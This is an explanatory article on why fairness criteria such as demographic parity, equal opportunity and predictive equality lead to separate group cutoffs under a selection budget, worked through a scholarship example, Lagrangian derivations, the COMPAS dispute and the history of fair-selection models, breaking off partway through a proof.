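# Group-specific cutoffs in fair selection under a budget

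## What is being decided, and what do the fairness criteria demand?

Many institutions have to choose a limited number of people from a larger pool. A university has fewer places than applicants, a lender has too little capital to lend to every creditworthy borrower, and a jail has a fixed number of beds. To guide the choice, they estimate each person's probability of some outcome, such as graduating, repaying a loan, or committing a violent crime if released. When the pool contains groups that differ by race, sex or some other attribute, institutions usually select some groups at higher rates than others. Researchers in computer science, economics and law have proposed formal criteria for when these differences are unfair. A decision maker who ignores the criteria does best by applying one cutoff on the estimated probability to everyone, but one who has to satisfy a criterion usually does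 best with a separate cutoff for each group.

### People, scores and places

Every person in the pool has features X, meaning whatever the decision maker knows about them: grades, age, prior convictions, perhaps their group G. Every person also has an outcome Y, equal to 1 if the outcome of interest occurs and 0 if it does not, and nobody knows Y at the time of the decision. The true score of someone with features x is the actual conditional probability

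r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

and a risk score s(x) is an estimate of it. The two can come apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a risk tool may report something like a decile from 1 to 10, which may bear only a loose relation to the true score. For the moment, suppose the estimates are exact.

The decision D is 1 if the decision maker selects a person and 0 otherwise. A decision rule d(x) gives the probability of selecting someone with features x, which is usually 0 or 1. The budget b caps the share of the pool that the rule may select, so E[d(X)] ≤ b. A success is a selected person who has the outcome. The decision maker wants as many successes as possible, which means maximising E[d(X) r(X)].

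The mathematics is the same when selection means jail, although "success" then sounds odd. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) study defendants awaiting trial. They set Y = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and count detaining that defendant as the benefit.

Scholarships and detention differ in which mistake hurts the person being judged. A false positive is a selected person who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is a person who has the outcome but is not selected. For a scholarship fund, a false negative is a student who would have graduated but got no money. A false positive wastes the fund's money but does the student little harm. In detention, the false positive is harmed by being jailed for a crime they would not have committed, while the false negative is released.

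The label alone does not show whether selection helps or harms. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that the US federal courts use a risk tool called the PCRA to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score can bring help instead of a penalty. Sometimes whether selection helps also depends on the person's outcome. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give the example of a treatment with severe side effects, which is good for a patient who has the disease and bad for one who does not. This is partly true of loans too, since a borrower who defaults pays fees and penalties and finds it harder to get credit later.

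### Why one cutoff is best when only successes count

Suppose a fund has 60 scholarships for 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The outcome is graduation. The applicants' scores are as follows.

| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 70 |

The fund should expect 24 of the 30 people in group A with a score of 0.8 to graduate, and the same calculation applies to each row of the column. In total, it should expect 46 of the 100 people in group A and 32 of the 100 in group B to graduate, so the groups' base rates are 46% and 32%.

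If a rule selects someone with a lower score while passing over someone with a higher one, swapping the two raises expected successes by the difference between their scores. For instance, replacing someone at 0.4 with someone at 0.6 adds 0.2 expected successes. The number of people selected stays the same, so the budget still holds. Repeating these swaps until no such pair remains produces a rule under which everyone selected scores at least as high as everyone passed over, which is a single cutoff.

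In the example, the cutoff is 0.6. It selects 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, which uses the whole budget of 60 places, and it yields 30 expected successes from A and 14 from B. No other way of allocating 60 places yields more than this total of 44. If the fund has to use a different rule to meet a fairness criterion, the shortfall from 44 is the cost of fairness.

Places can also run out partway through a set of people with the same score. With 50 places, the 40 people at 0.8 would all get one, and the 20 people at 0.6 would compete for the remaining ten. The fund could choose among those 20 by lottery and lose nothing, because they all have the same score.

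Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues replace the budget with a fixed penalty c for each selection, measured in successes. The decision maker maximises E[d(X)(r(X) − c)]. Selecting a person raises this total exactly when their score exceeds c, so the best rule is again a single cutoff, now at c. This cutoff comes from a judgement about the benefits and drawbacks of selection, whereas the cutoff under a budget comes from the number of places and the scores in the pool. Both versions select the same people if c is set suitably. In the example, any c above 0.4 and up to 0.6 selects the same 60 people.

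The swapping argument doesn't use anyone's group. Group membership may still help calculate the scores if people with the same grades graduate at different rates in different groups. A group-aware rule may use membership when deciding on a person, in either the score or the cutoff, and a group-blind rule may not.

### The criteria

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which shares its title with the 2018 paper, sort formal definitions of fairness into two families. Some limit the influence of race, sex and similar traits on decisions, and the plainest example is a ban on group-aware rules. Others limit the disparities that decisions produce. Separate cutoffs arise from this second family, in which most definitions compare a single rate across groups but differ in which rate they use.

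Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues call equal selection rates across groups statistical parity. They also consider a conditional version, which requires equal selection rates only among people who match on some "legitimate" factor L, such as number of prior convictions: P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B) for every value l.

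Demographic parity ignores the outcome altogether. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a rule can meet it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that when base rates differ, the criterion forbids even a perfect forecaster from selecting exactly the people who have the outcome. Their own proposals bring the outcome in. Equal opportunity looks only at people who have the outcome and requires equal true positive rates among them:

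P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Predictive equality, a name from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, does the same for people who do not have the outcome. It requires equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

Equalized odds, also known as separation, is the two together:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and y = 1.

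Which of these criteria suits a problem depends on whether selection helps or harms. Hardt and colleagues treat Y = 1 as the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity protects people who would repay from being denied the loan. In detention, the natural concern is for people who would not have offended, and predictive equality addresses that concern. The two criteria are closely related. If a bank records "default" instead of "repay" as the outcome and "deny" instead of "lend" as the decision, equal true positive rates become equal false positive rates, with no change in who gets a loan. This probably explains why Corbett-Davies and Goel, whose lending example counts denial as the positive decision, describe equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, which looks like the reverse of the original definition.

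The remaining criteria start from the decision and ask about the outcome. Predictive parity requires equal precision, that is, the same share of successes among the people selected in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Sufficiency adds the same requirement for the people passed over:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B) for d = 0 and d = 1.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that the direction of conditioning reflects whose viewpoint a criterion takes. A lender cares what share of its loans are repaid, which is precision, while an applicant who knows she would repay cares more about her chance of getting the loan, which depends on error rates.

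All of these criteria have looser versions, which allow a small gap between the groups or require a minimum ratio between the two rates. One version of demographic parity that Hardt and colleagues discuss requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The scholarship example falls below that minimum, because its selection rates of 20% and 40% give a ratio of 0.5.

### Calibration

Calibration concerns the scores and not the decisions. A score is calibrated if, among people with score s, a share s has the outcome:

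P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Calibration within groups requires the score to be calibrated in each group separately, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. Without this, a decision maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. For example, a score of 0.6 might correspond to a 70% chance of graduating in one group and a 50% chance in the other. The case for a single cutoff depends on the score meaning the same thing for everybody.

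Chouldechova, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, uses a weaker definition of calibration. A score is calibrated in this sense if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the extreme example of the score 1 − r(x), which meets this definition although it ranks everyone backwards.

The stronger definition rules that out, but meeting it is still weak evidence that a score is good. If everyone in group A of the example gets a score of 0.46 and everyone in group B gets 0.32, calibration within groups holds perfectly, because each score equals its group's overall success rate. A fund using these scores would give all 60 scholarships to people drawn at random from group A and expect 27.6 successes, compared with 44 under the finer scores.

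Calibration and predictive parity are different properties for scores with more than two values, though Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues mention that calibration is sometimes called predictive parity. Chouldechova warns that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, and the example population shows how.

### One standard, different rates

With the cutoff at 0.6 for everybody, the two groups come out like this.

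| Rate under the single cutoff | Group A | Group B | Criterion that would equalise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 65% (30 of 46) | 44% (14 of 32) | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 18.5% (10 of 54) | 8.8% (6 of 68) | Predictive equality |
| Precision | 75% (30 of 40) | 70% (14 of 20) | Predictive parity |
| Share with the outcome among those passed over | 27% (16 of 60) | 22.5% (18 of 80) | Sufficiency, with equal precision |

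The fund held both groups to the same standard, although every rate differs between them. In both groups, the lowest score among scholarship recipients was 0.6, and the highest among those who missed out was 0.4. The scores are also calibrated within each group by construction.

The source of the gaps is easiest to see in precision, which is the average score of the people selected. In group A, 30 of the 40 people selected have a score of 0.8, while in group B only 10 of the 20 do. So the average is higher in A, even though both groups have the same cutoff, the lowest score that gets a place.

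Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the cutoff, where a slightly higher or lower standard would change the decision. Selection rates, error rates and precision are averages that include people far from the margin, so they depend on how scores are spread within each group as well as on where the cutoff lies. The gaps may still be unjust, but that is a moral question the arithmetic does not settle.

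The problem first drew attention when people tried to detect discrimination by human decision makers. The economist Gary Becker proposed what is now the standard outcome test. If a bank's loans to one group are repaid more often than its loans to another, the bank is presumably holding the first group to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how this test can give the wrong answer. Imagine that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search everyone above 10% will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. Under the outcome test, this difference would be evidence that police set a lower threshold for searching black drivers, even though the threshold is 10% for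 both groups.

Comparing more rates does not necessarily help. The same authors construct a case in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both comparisons suggest that the group police search more often faces a lower cutoff, which is correct if the cutoffs are 30% and 35%. But with differently shaped score distributions, cutoffs of 30% and 25% produce the same four rates, and the other group faces the lower cutoff.

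In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove that a group with both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate among those selected faces a higher cutoff, provided that its share of the people at each score rises or falls steadily as the score goes up. They found that this condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches. In the scholarship example, group B has the lower selection rate but group A has the higher success rate, so the test correctly flags neither group.

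For predictive parity and the error rates, the conflict is partly plain algebra. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its precision, and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. Chouldechova starts from the identity

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the rule produces no false positives. For example, if group B had group A's precision and true positive rate, its false positive rate would be about 10%, compared with 18.5% in A.

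This identity explains much of the argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not also have had equal error rates.

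Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores, before anyone picks a cutoff. They require scores to be calibrated within each group. They also require the average score to be the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who do not. These conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the forecasts are perfect. In the example, the average score among people who have the outcome is 0.60 in group A and 0.45 in group B. Among people who do not, it is 0.34 and 0.26.

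Diabetes screening is an example with real data and no shortage of places. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated the diabetes risk of about 15,000 US adults from their age, body mass index and race. Incidence was 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among White Americans. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would screen 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the White Americans. The false positive rates would be 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans.

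They also prove that such gaps are typical. When the best cutoff lies strictly between 0 and 1, for almost every possible set of group score distributions, no rule that makes the best decision for each person satisfies demographic parity or predictive equality. "Almost every" has a technical meaning, but roughly, equality would require a coincidence that a tiny change in one group's distribution would undo.

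Moving the shared cutoff does not remove the gap in the scholarship example either. With a cutoff of 0.8, the fund would select 30 people from group A and 10 from group B, and with a cutoff of 0.4, it would select 60 and 30. The selection rates become equal only when the fund selects everybody or nobody.

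## Why do a budget and a fairness constraint lead to separate cutoffs?

If the scholarship fund wants equal selection rates and still has 60 scholarships to hand out, it has to move some of them from group A to group B. Expected successes are highest when the scholarships within each group go to its highest scorers, so each group has its own cutoff.

### Swaps inside a group

Demographic parity is the simplest case. The groups are the same size, so equal selection rates and a budget of 60 give each group 30 places. The swapping argument for a single cutoff still works if both people in a swap belong to the same group. Such a swap leaves each group with 30 places, so the budget holds and the selection rates stay equal.

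Each group's places therefore go to its highest scorers. In group A, these are the 30 people at 0.8. In group B, they are the ten people at 0.8, the ten at 0.6 and the ten at 0.4. The cutoffs are 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the fund expects 24 + 18 = 42 successes, two fewer than the 44 it could expect without the constraint.

Swaps across groups would still raise the expected number of successes. Replacing someone in group B who has a 0.4 chance of success with someone in group A who has a 0.6 chance adds 0.2 expected successes, but it breaks parity.

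Together, demographic parity and a budget largely determine whom the fund selects. If the budget covers 30% of the pool, the fund selects the top 30% of each group, and each group's cutoff is the score at which its top 30% begins. The two cutoffs differ unless the top 30% begins at the same score in both groups.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, extend this reasoning to looser versions of demographic parity, which cap the gap between selection rates or set a minimum ratio. Whatever the selection rates, the best rule must select the highest-scoring people in each group, because otherwise swapping in a higher-scoring person from the same group would improve it. They also describe how to reach this rule from the unconstrained one. The decision maker drops the lowest-scoring people selected in the group with the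 higher rate and adds the highest-scoring people passed over in the other group, until the constraint holds. In the example, full parity takes ten of these replacements, each of which reduces the number of successes by 0.2. Five replacements would bring the selection rates to 35% and 25% and reduce the number of successes by one.

### When the criterion compares error rates

For equal opportunity, swaps inside a group are not enough, because a swap in group B changes the number of successes selected from B and therefore B's true positive rate. A rule that satisfied the criterion before the swap violates it afterwards.

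The same argument applies when the expected number of successes is written in terms of the common true positive rate, which is the share of capable people selected in each group. The fund expects 78 people in the pool to be capable of graduating, 46 in A and 32 in B, so its expected successes are 78 times that rate. The best rule therefore has the highest common rate that the budget allows.

Take a rate of 50%, which requires 23 successes from A and 16 from B. The fund uses the fewest places if it starts with the highest scores. Group A then needs 28.75 places, all for people at 0.8. Group B needs 25, for everyone at 0.8 and 0.6 and half the people at 0.4. That comes to 53.75 places, so the rate can go higher. A rule that put lower scorers ahead of higher scorers in either group would need more places to reach 50%, and would run out sooner. The highest rate the fund can reach is about 54.3%,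 with 31.6 places for A, 28.4 for B and 42.3 expected successes. (The fractions are averages over a lottery, explained below.)

Under predictive equality, the fund wants the lowest common false positive rate at which it can still fill all 60 places. Every scholarship produces either a success or a false positive, so if the fund awards all 60, the number of successes is 60 minus the number of false positives. The fund expects 122 people in the pool not to graduate, so its expected number of successes is 60 minus 122 times the common rate.

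Within each group, the highest scorers fail least often, so selecting them fills the most places for a given number of false positives. At a false positive rate of 15%, group A could fill 35.25 places and group B 27. The total is 62.25, so a lower rate is enough to fill the 60 places. At about 14.1%, the fund gives 34.0 places to A and 26.0 to B and expects 42.8 successes.

In general, if b is the budget and q is the base rate of the whole pool, then under equal opportunity, successes as a share of the pool equal q times the common true positive rate. Under predictive equality, they equal b minus (1 − q) times the common false positive rate.

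The solutions turn out to be very similar.

| Constraint | Places for A | Places for B | A's ten people at 0.6 who get a place | B's ten people at 0.4 who get a place | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 44 |
| Predictive equality | 34.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 42.8 |
| Equal opportunity | 31.6 | 28.4 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 42.3 |
| Demographic parity | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 42 |

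All four rules select everyone who scores 0.8 in either group and everyone who scores 0.6 in group B. They differ only in how they divide the last ten places between ten people in A who score 0.6 and ten people in B who score 0.4. Giving one of those places to B instead of A reduces the expected number of successes by 0.2.

### Ties and lotteries

The fund can't award 1.6 scholarships, and a plain cutoff can't select just one or two of the ten people at 0.6, because it treats everyone with the same score alike. In group A, a plain cutoff can select 0, 30, 40, 60 or 100 people, for true positive rates of 0%, 52%, 65%, 83% or 100%. In group B, the possible rates are 0%, 25%, 44%, 56% and 100%. The two groups' rates can match only at 0% or 100%. Since the fund can't afford to select everyone, only plain cutoffs that select nobody satisfy equal opportunity within the budget. Predictive equality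 has the same problem.

A lottery at the cutoff solves this. Under equal opportunity, the cutoffs are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Each of A's ten people at 0.6 gets a 16% chance of a scholarship, and each of B's ten people at 0.4 gets an 84% chance. To avoid going over budget, the fund can give 32 places to A and 28 to B about 60% of the time, and 31 to A and 29 to B otherwise, drawing names among the tied people in each group. The true positive rates are then equal on average over the draws, though not in each one.

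Predictive equality has the same two cutoffs but different odds, 40% and 60%. Without the constraint, the fund could break ties however it liked. With the constraint, who wins within a group still doesn't affect the number of successes, but the odds determine how many places each group gets, and therefore whether the constraint holds.

The difficulty disappears if scores are continuous, so that no appreciable share of the pool has exactly the same score. Raising a cutoff slightly then removes only a few people, so a group's selection rate and error rates change smoothly, and the fund can hit any rate exactly with a plain cutoff. Papers on the subject often assume continuous scores. Lipton and colleagues, for instance, require true scores to have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, which ensures that the best rule is unique and needs no lottery. A score calculated from many detailed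 features is nearly continuous, but a risk tool that reports only deciles is not.

### A price on places and a price on unfairness

Lagrange multipliers give the same answer and also show how far apart the cutoffs should be. The method attaches a price to each constraint and then maximises successes minus the charges. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the pool, both 0.5 in the example, and let q_A and q_B be their base rates, 0.46 and 0.32. Let m be the price of a place and k the price of a gap between the groups. For demographic parity, the expression to maximise is

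E[d r] − m(E[d] − b) − k(E[d | G = A] − E[d | G = B]).

The selection rate in group A is an average over A alone, so each person in A has 1/p_A times as much weight in it as in an average over the whole pool. Selecting someone in A with score r therefore adds r − m − k/p_A to the expression, and selecting someone in B adds r − m + k/p_B. The expression is largest when the fund selects everyone who adds a positive amount:

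in group A, r > m + k/p_A

in group B, r > m − k/p_B.

The multiplier k is positive when group A would have the higher selection rate without the constraint, so the constraint raises A's cutoff and lowers B's. The average of the two cutoffs, weighted by each group's share, is still p_A m + k + p_B m − k = m. If one group is much smaller, its cutoff moves much further than the other's, because a few places change its selection rate a lot.

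This rule also solves the original problem if, for some k and some m of at least zero, it uses the whole budget and leaves no gap. Both charges are then zero, so the expression equals the rule's successes. Any other rule that meets the constraints has no gap and stays within the budget, so its successes are at most its value of the expression. That value can't exceed the maximum, which the first rule attains.

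The value m is the number of successes that one more scholarship would add. Under demographic parity, the fund has to give half of a 61st scholarship to someone at 0.6 in group A and half to someone at 0.2 in group B, which adds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 successes. Taking away the 60th scholarship removes half from someone at 0.8 and half from someone at 0.4, which loses 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 successes. Any m between 0.4 and 0.6 is consistent with the solution, and a finer spread of scores would narrow this range to a single number. The cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.4 correspond to m = 0.6 and k = 0.1.

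For equal opportunity, the gap concerns people who have the outcome. Someone in group A with score r has the outcome with probability r, so selecting them adds r/(p_A q_A) to A's true positive rate, on the same scale as before. The person's contribution to the whole expression is r − m − k r/(p_A q_A). Solving for the scores at which it is positive gives

in group A, r > m / (1 − k/(p_A q_A))

in group B, r > m / (1 + k/(p_B q_B)).

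The constraint now rescales m instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. The fund acts as if a success in group A were worth 1 − k/(p_A q_A) and a success in group B were worth 1 + k/(p_B q_B), and it still awards a scholarship only if the expected value is at least m. In the example, m is about 0.498 and k about 0.039, so a success in A counts as 0.83 and one in B as 1.24. Dividing 0.498 by these values gives the cutoffs, 0.6 and 0.4. A 61st scholarship would go to group A with a probability of about 49% and to group B otherwise, and would add about half a success.

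Predictive equality rescales the cost of failures. Someone in A with score r fails with probability 1 − r, so their contribution is r − m − k(1 − r)/(p_A(1 − q_A)). The condition for selecting them is simplest when written as a limit on the chance of failure:

in group A, 1 − r < (1 − m) / (1 + k/(p_A(1 − q_A)))

in group B, 1 − r < (1 − m) / (1 − k/(p_B(1 − q_B))).

In the example, m is about 0.509 and k is about 0.062. The fund tolerates a 40% chance of failure in group A and a 60% chance in group B, so the cutoffs are again 0.6 and 0.4.

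Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, explain why these three criteria all lead to cutoffs. Within each group, selecting a person changes the gap by an amount that is linear in that person's score. The person's total contribution is therefore also linear in the score, so it crosses zero at most once. If the effect on the gap depended on some other feature, two people in the same group with the same score could face different cutoffs.

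Their objective assigns a fixed penalty to each type of error and has no budget, so a constant c replaces m. The demographic parity cutoffs then become c + k/p_A and c − k/p_B. Their analysis also covers pools with more than two groups. Under demographic parity, each group has its own k, the ks sum to zero, and the share-weighted average of the cutoffs stays the same.

### Where the argument comes from

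The mathematics is much older than the literature on algorithmic fairness. Statisticians testing one hypothesis against another usually cap how often the test raises false alarms. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that the test which detects the most real effects under such a cap rejects the null hypothesis when the data are sufficiently more likely under the alternative. The fund's problem has the same structure, because the fund chooses whom to select as a statistician chooses which data should count as a rejection. Successes correspond to detections, and the budget corresponds to the cap on false alarms.

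Zeng and colleagues make this connection explicit with a generalised version of the lemma that allows several constraints. The best rule selects wherever the benefit exceeds a weighted sum of the constraint terms. Where the two are equal, it may select with any probability, which permits lotteries at the cutoff.

In the early 1970s, psychologists who studied tests for jobs and colleges faced the same kind of selection problem and disagreed about what made a test fair to minority applicants. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that each group's selection rate should be proportional to the share of that group that would succeed. For the scholarship fund, that would mean a ratio of 46 to 32, or about 35.4 places for A and 24.6 for B, with 43.1 expected successes.

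In *Bias in Selection*, Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. She called this the equal opportunity model. More than forty years later, Hardt and colleagues gave the same condition the same name without citing her.

Cole also assumed a fixed number of openings. In her examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and test scores and later performance follow a bivariate normal distribution in each group. She looked for one test-score cutoff per group, so she had two unknowns and two equations, one for the number of openings and one for fairness. She solved them by trying values and consulting printed tables. But she assumed that each group would have a cutoff, and did not ask whether another kind of rule could satisfy the same criterion with more successes.

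Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su supplied an objective in 1975, and Su's *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* (1976) sets out the method at length. The institution first states how much it values each of four outcomes in each group: accepting or rejecting someone who would succeed, and accepting or rejecting someone who would fail. It then chooses the cutoffs that maximise expected value, given the share of applicants it can accept. Su shows that at the best cutoffs, the expected gain from accepting one more person is the same in every group. If it were higher in one group, moving a place to that group would raise the total expected value. This common gain is m. When the institution values outcomes identically in both groups, everyone at a cutoff has the same chance of success, so the rule is again a single cutoff.

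*An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection* (Petersen, 1976) developed a similar model for selection with and without a limit on places. Petersen and Melvin Novick also published an evaluation of the competing fairness models that year.

Su applied the model to ten hypothetical cases from Cole, working backwards from a fairness criterion to the values it implied. In one case, the test predicts equally well in both groups, and about 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed. A single cutoff for both groups would be a 66% chance of success, and it would admit about 4 of the 100 minority applicants and 96 of the 400 majority applicants. Under Cole's criterion, the cutoffs are 49% for the minority and 68% for the majority, and they admit about 16 minority and 84 majority applicants.

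In another case, where only 16% of minority applicants would succeed, the cutoffs under Cole's criterion are 25% and 73%. Across the ten cases, the minority cutoff ranged from 0.35 to 2.95 times the majority cutoff.

Su regarded this variation as a defect. An institution that adopts Cole's criterion implicitly values successes in one group above successes in the other, by an amount that depends on the applicant pool and that the institution never chose. The Lagrangian makes this point exact, since k is an output of the calculation rather than an input. In the scholarship example, equal opportunity commits the fund to valuing a success in B 1.5 times as much as a success in A. Su preferred institutions to state such values openly, and concluded that no selection procedure could be fair for everyone, because people would disagree about the values.

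This is a good reason to calculate the implied values before adopting a criterion, but it doesn't show that the criterion is wrong. Someone who cares about equal rates can accept whatever weights produce them. Fixing the weights in advance has the opposite drawback, because the rates then vary with the pool.

### Equal opportunity in machine learning

Hardt and colleagues approached the problem in 2016 from machine learning, where an organisation may already have a complicated model that produces scores. They wanted to make the organisation's decisions satisfy equal opportunity without retraining the model. Their method needs only each person's score and group at the time of the decision, plus aggregate data on how scores relate to outcomes in each group.

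They derive the cutoffs geometrically. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff, giving the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for both groups, so their points must be at the same height. At any given height, the best point for a group is the one furthest to the left, which has the lowest false positive rate. That point lies on the edge of what the group's scores can achieve, and a plain cutoff reaches it if the curves are continuous. They choose the height by weighing false positives against false negatives, whereas a fund with 60 scholarships would choose the height at which it awards all 60.

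They also prove that, if the scores are true scores, a decision maker loses nothing by ignoring everything except score and group. Any rule that uses all of a person's features can be replaced by one that takes only the person's score and group, randomly draws the features of someone with the same score and group, and applies the original rule to those features. People with the same true score have the same chance of the outcome, so the new rule has the same selection rates, error rates and expected successes as the original. The result holds for any criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes.

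Cole objected that when a test predicts poorly for one group, selecting on the chance of success reduces that group's chances of selection, because few of its members can show a high probability of succeeding. Hardt and colleagues raise a similar concern in their case for equal opportunity. They argue that it makes poor prediction a problem for the decision maker, who then has an incentive to improve it. The decision maker has to accept enough people from the poorly predicted group to match the other group's true positive rate, including more who will fail. It can reduce those failures by collecting better data, which the applicants can't do.

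Their case study uses 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. The lender profits from borrowers who have at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so the most profitable rule applies that single cutoff to everyone's chance of repayment. This already requires a different credit-score cutoff for each group, because the same score corresponded to different default rates in different groups. Using one credit-score cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity earned 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%.

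These figures depend heavily on the setting. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account as the outcome, partly because it illustrates the criteria better, but it is much more common than default on a particular new loan. Their lender also had no fixed number of loans to make. In their data, the lender lost less than a quarter as much profit under equal opportunity as under demographic parity. The scholarship fund, which has to fill exactly 60 places, loses 1.7 successes under equal opportunity and 2 under demographic parity.

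## What did Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove and measure?

Hardt and colleagues showed how to find a cutoff for each group, but they did not prove that these cutoffs do at least as well as any other rule with equal false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues published a proof the following year at KDD, a data mining conference. In their paper, selection means detention before trial. They also used records from Broward County, Florida, to estimate how much extra violent crime each fairness criterion would lead to.

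### Immediate utility

They judge a rule by what they call its immediate utility:

u(d, c) = E[Y d(X) − c d(X)].

The first term is proportional to the number of violent crimes that detention prevents, and the second to the number of people detained. The penalty c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the harm of one detention, measured in prevented crimes. With c = 0.25, for example, the benefit of detention equals its harm if one in four of the people a court jails would have committed a violent crime.

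The word "immediate" means the measure leaves out long-run effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of lending, where favouring minority borrowers might eventually spread wealth more productively and repair some of the harm from past under-investment.

The definition unrealistically treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, jailing the only carer of young children probably costs more than jailing someone without children. They say that relaxing both assumptions would not significantly affect their formal results. This holds under demographic parity because the swapping argument still works if the court ranks people by the net benefit of detaining them instead of by risk.

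Two further assumptions are more technical. The first is that the decision maker can tell each person's group from the features, so the rule may depend on group. The second is that the scores have a positive density between 0 and 1, which again removes the need for lotteries and leaves only one best rule.

### The theorem

Their main result, Theorem 3.2, gives the form of the best rule in four cases.

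| Constraint | Detain a person when | The cutoff depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | r(x) ≥ c | Nothing about the person |
| Demographic parity | r(x) ≥ t(g) | Group |
| Predictive equality | r(x) ≥ t′(g) | Group |
| Conditional statistical parity | r(x) ≥ t(g, l) | Group and the "legitimate" factors |

The cutoffs for predictive equality generally differ from those for demographic parity.

Conditional statistical parity compares detention rates only among people with the same legitimate factors L, such as the number of prior convictions. Swapping a detained person with a released person who has the same group and L leaves these rates unchanged, so each combination of group and L gets its own cutoff.

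The choice of L determines how demanding the criterion is. The criterion becomes demographic parity if L contains no features and requires nothing if L contains all of them. Meeting it does not necessarily reduce the overall gap between groups. If one group has more prior convictions on average, a court can detain its members more often overall while detaining people with the same number of convictions at the same rate in each group.

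The Lagrangian argument for demographic parity applies separately at each value of L. Among people with a given value, the average of the groups' cutoffs, weighted by each group's share of those people, equals c. Suppose c is 0.2 and three quarters of the defendants with no convictions are black. Cutoffs of 0.22 for black defendants and 0.14 for white defendants would meet this condition, since 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.2.

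This helps explain why an earlier method, proposed by Faisal Kamiran and colleagues, falls short. It equalises detention rates at each value of L while keeping the total number detained at that value unchanged. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the result is not optimal, even when the method starts from the best single cutoff. Keeping those totals fixed can, for example, leave the average cutoff higher among people with many convictions than among people with none. Moving some detentions from people with no convictions to people with many would then prevent more crime.

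The theorem does not include equal opportunity, but the result for predictive equality also applies to it. Reversing the labels for decisions and outcomes turns equal opportunity into predictive equality, with a cost of 1 − c in place of c.

### The proof for predictive equality

Predictive equality is the hardest case to prove because an ordinary swap can break it. A rule might satisfy the criterion but jail 100 people with a 20% risk while releasing 100 people from the same group with a 60% risk. Swapping them would reduce the number of people jailed who would not have offended from 80 to 40. The group's false positive rate would fall and no longer match the other group's.

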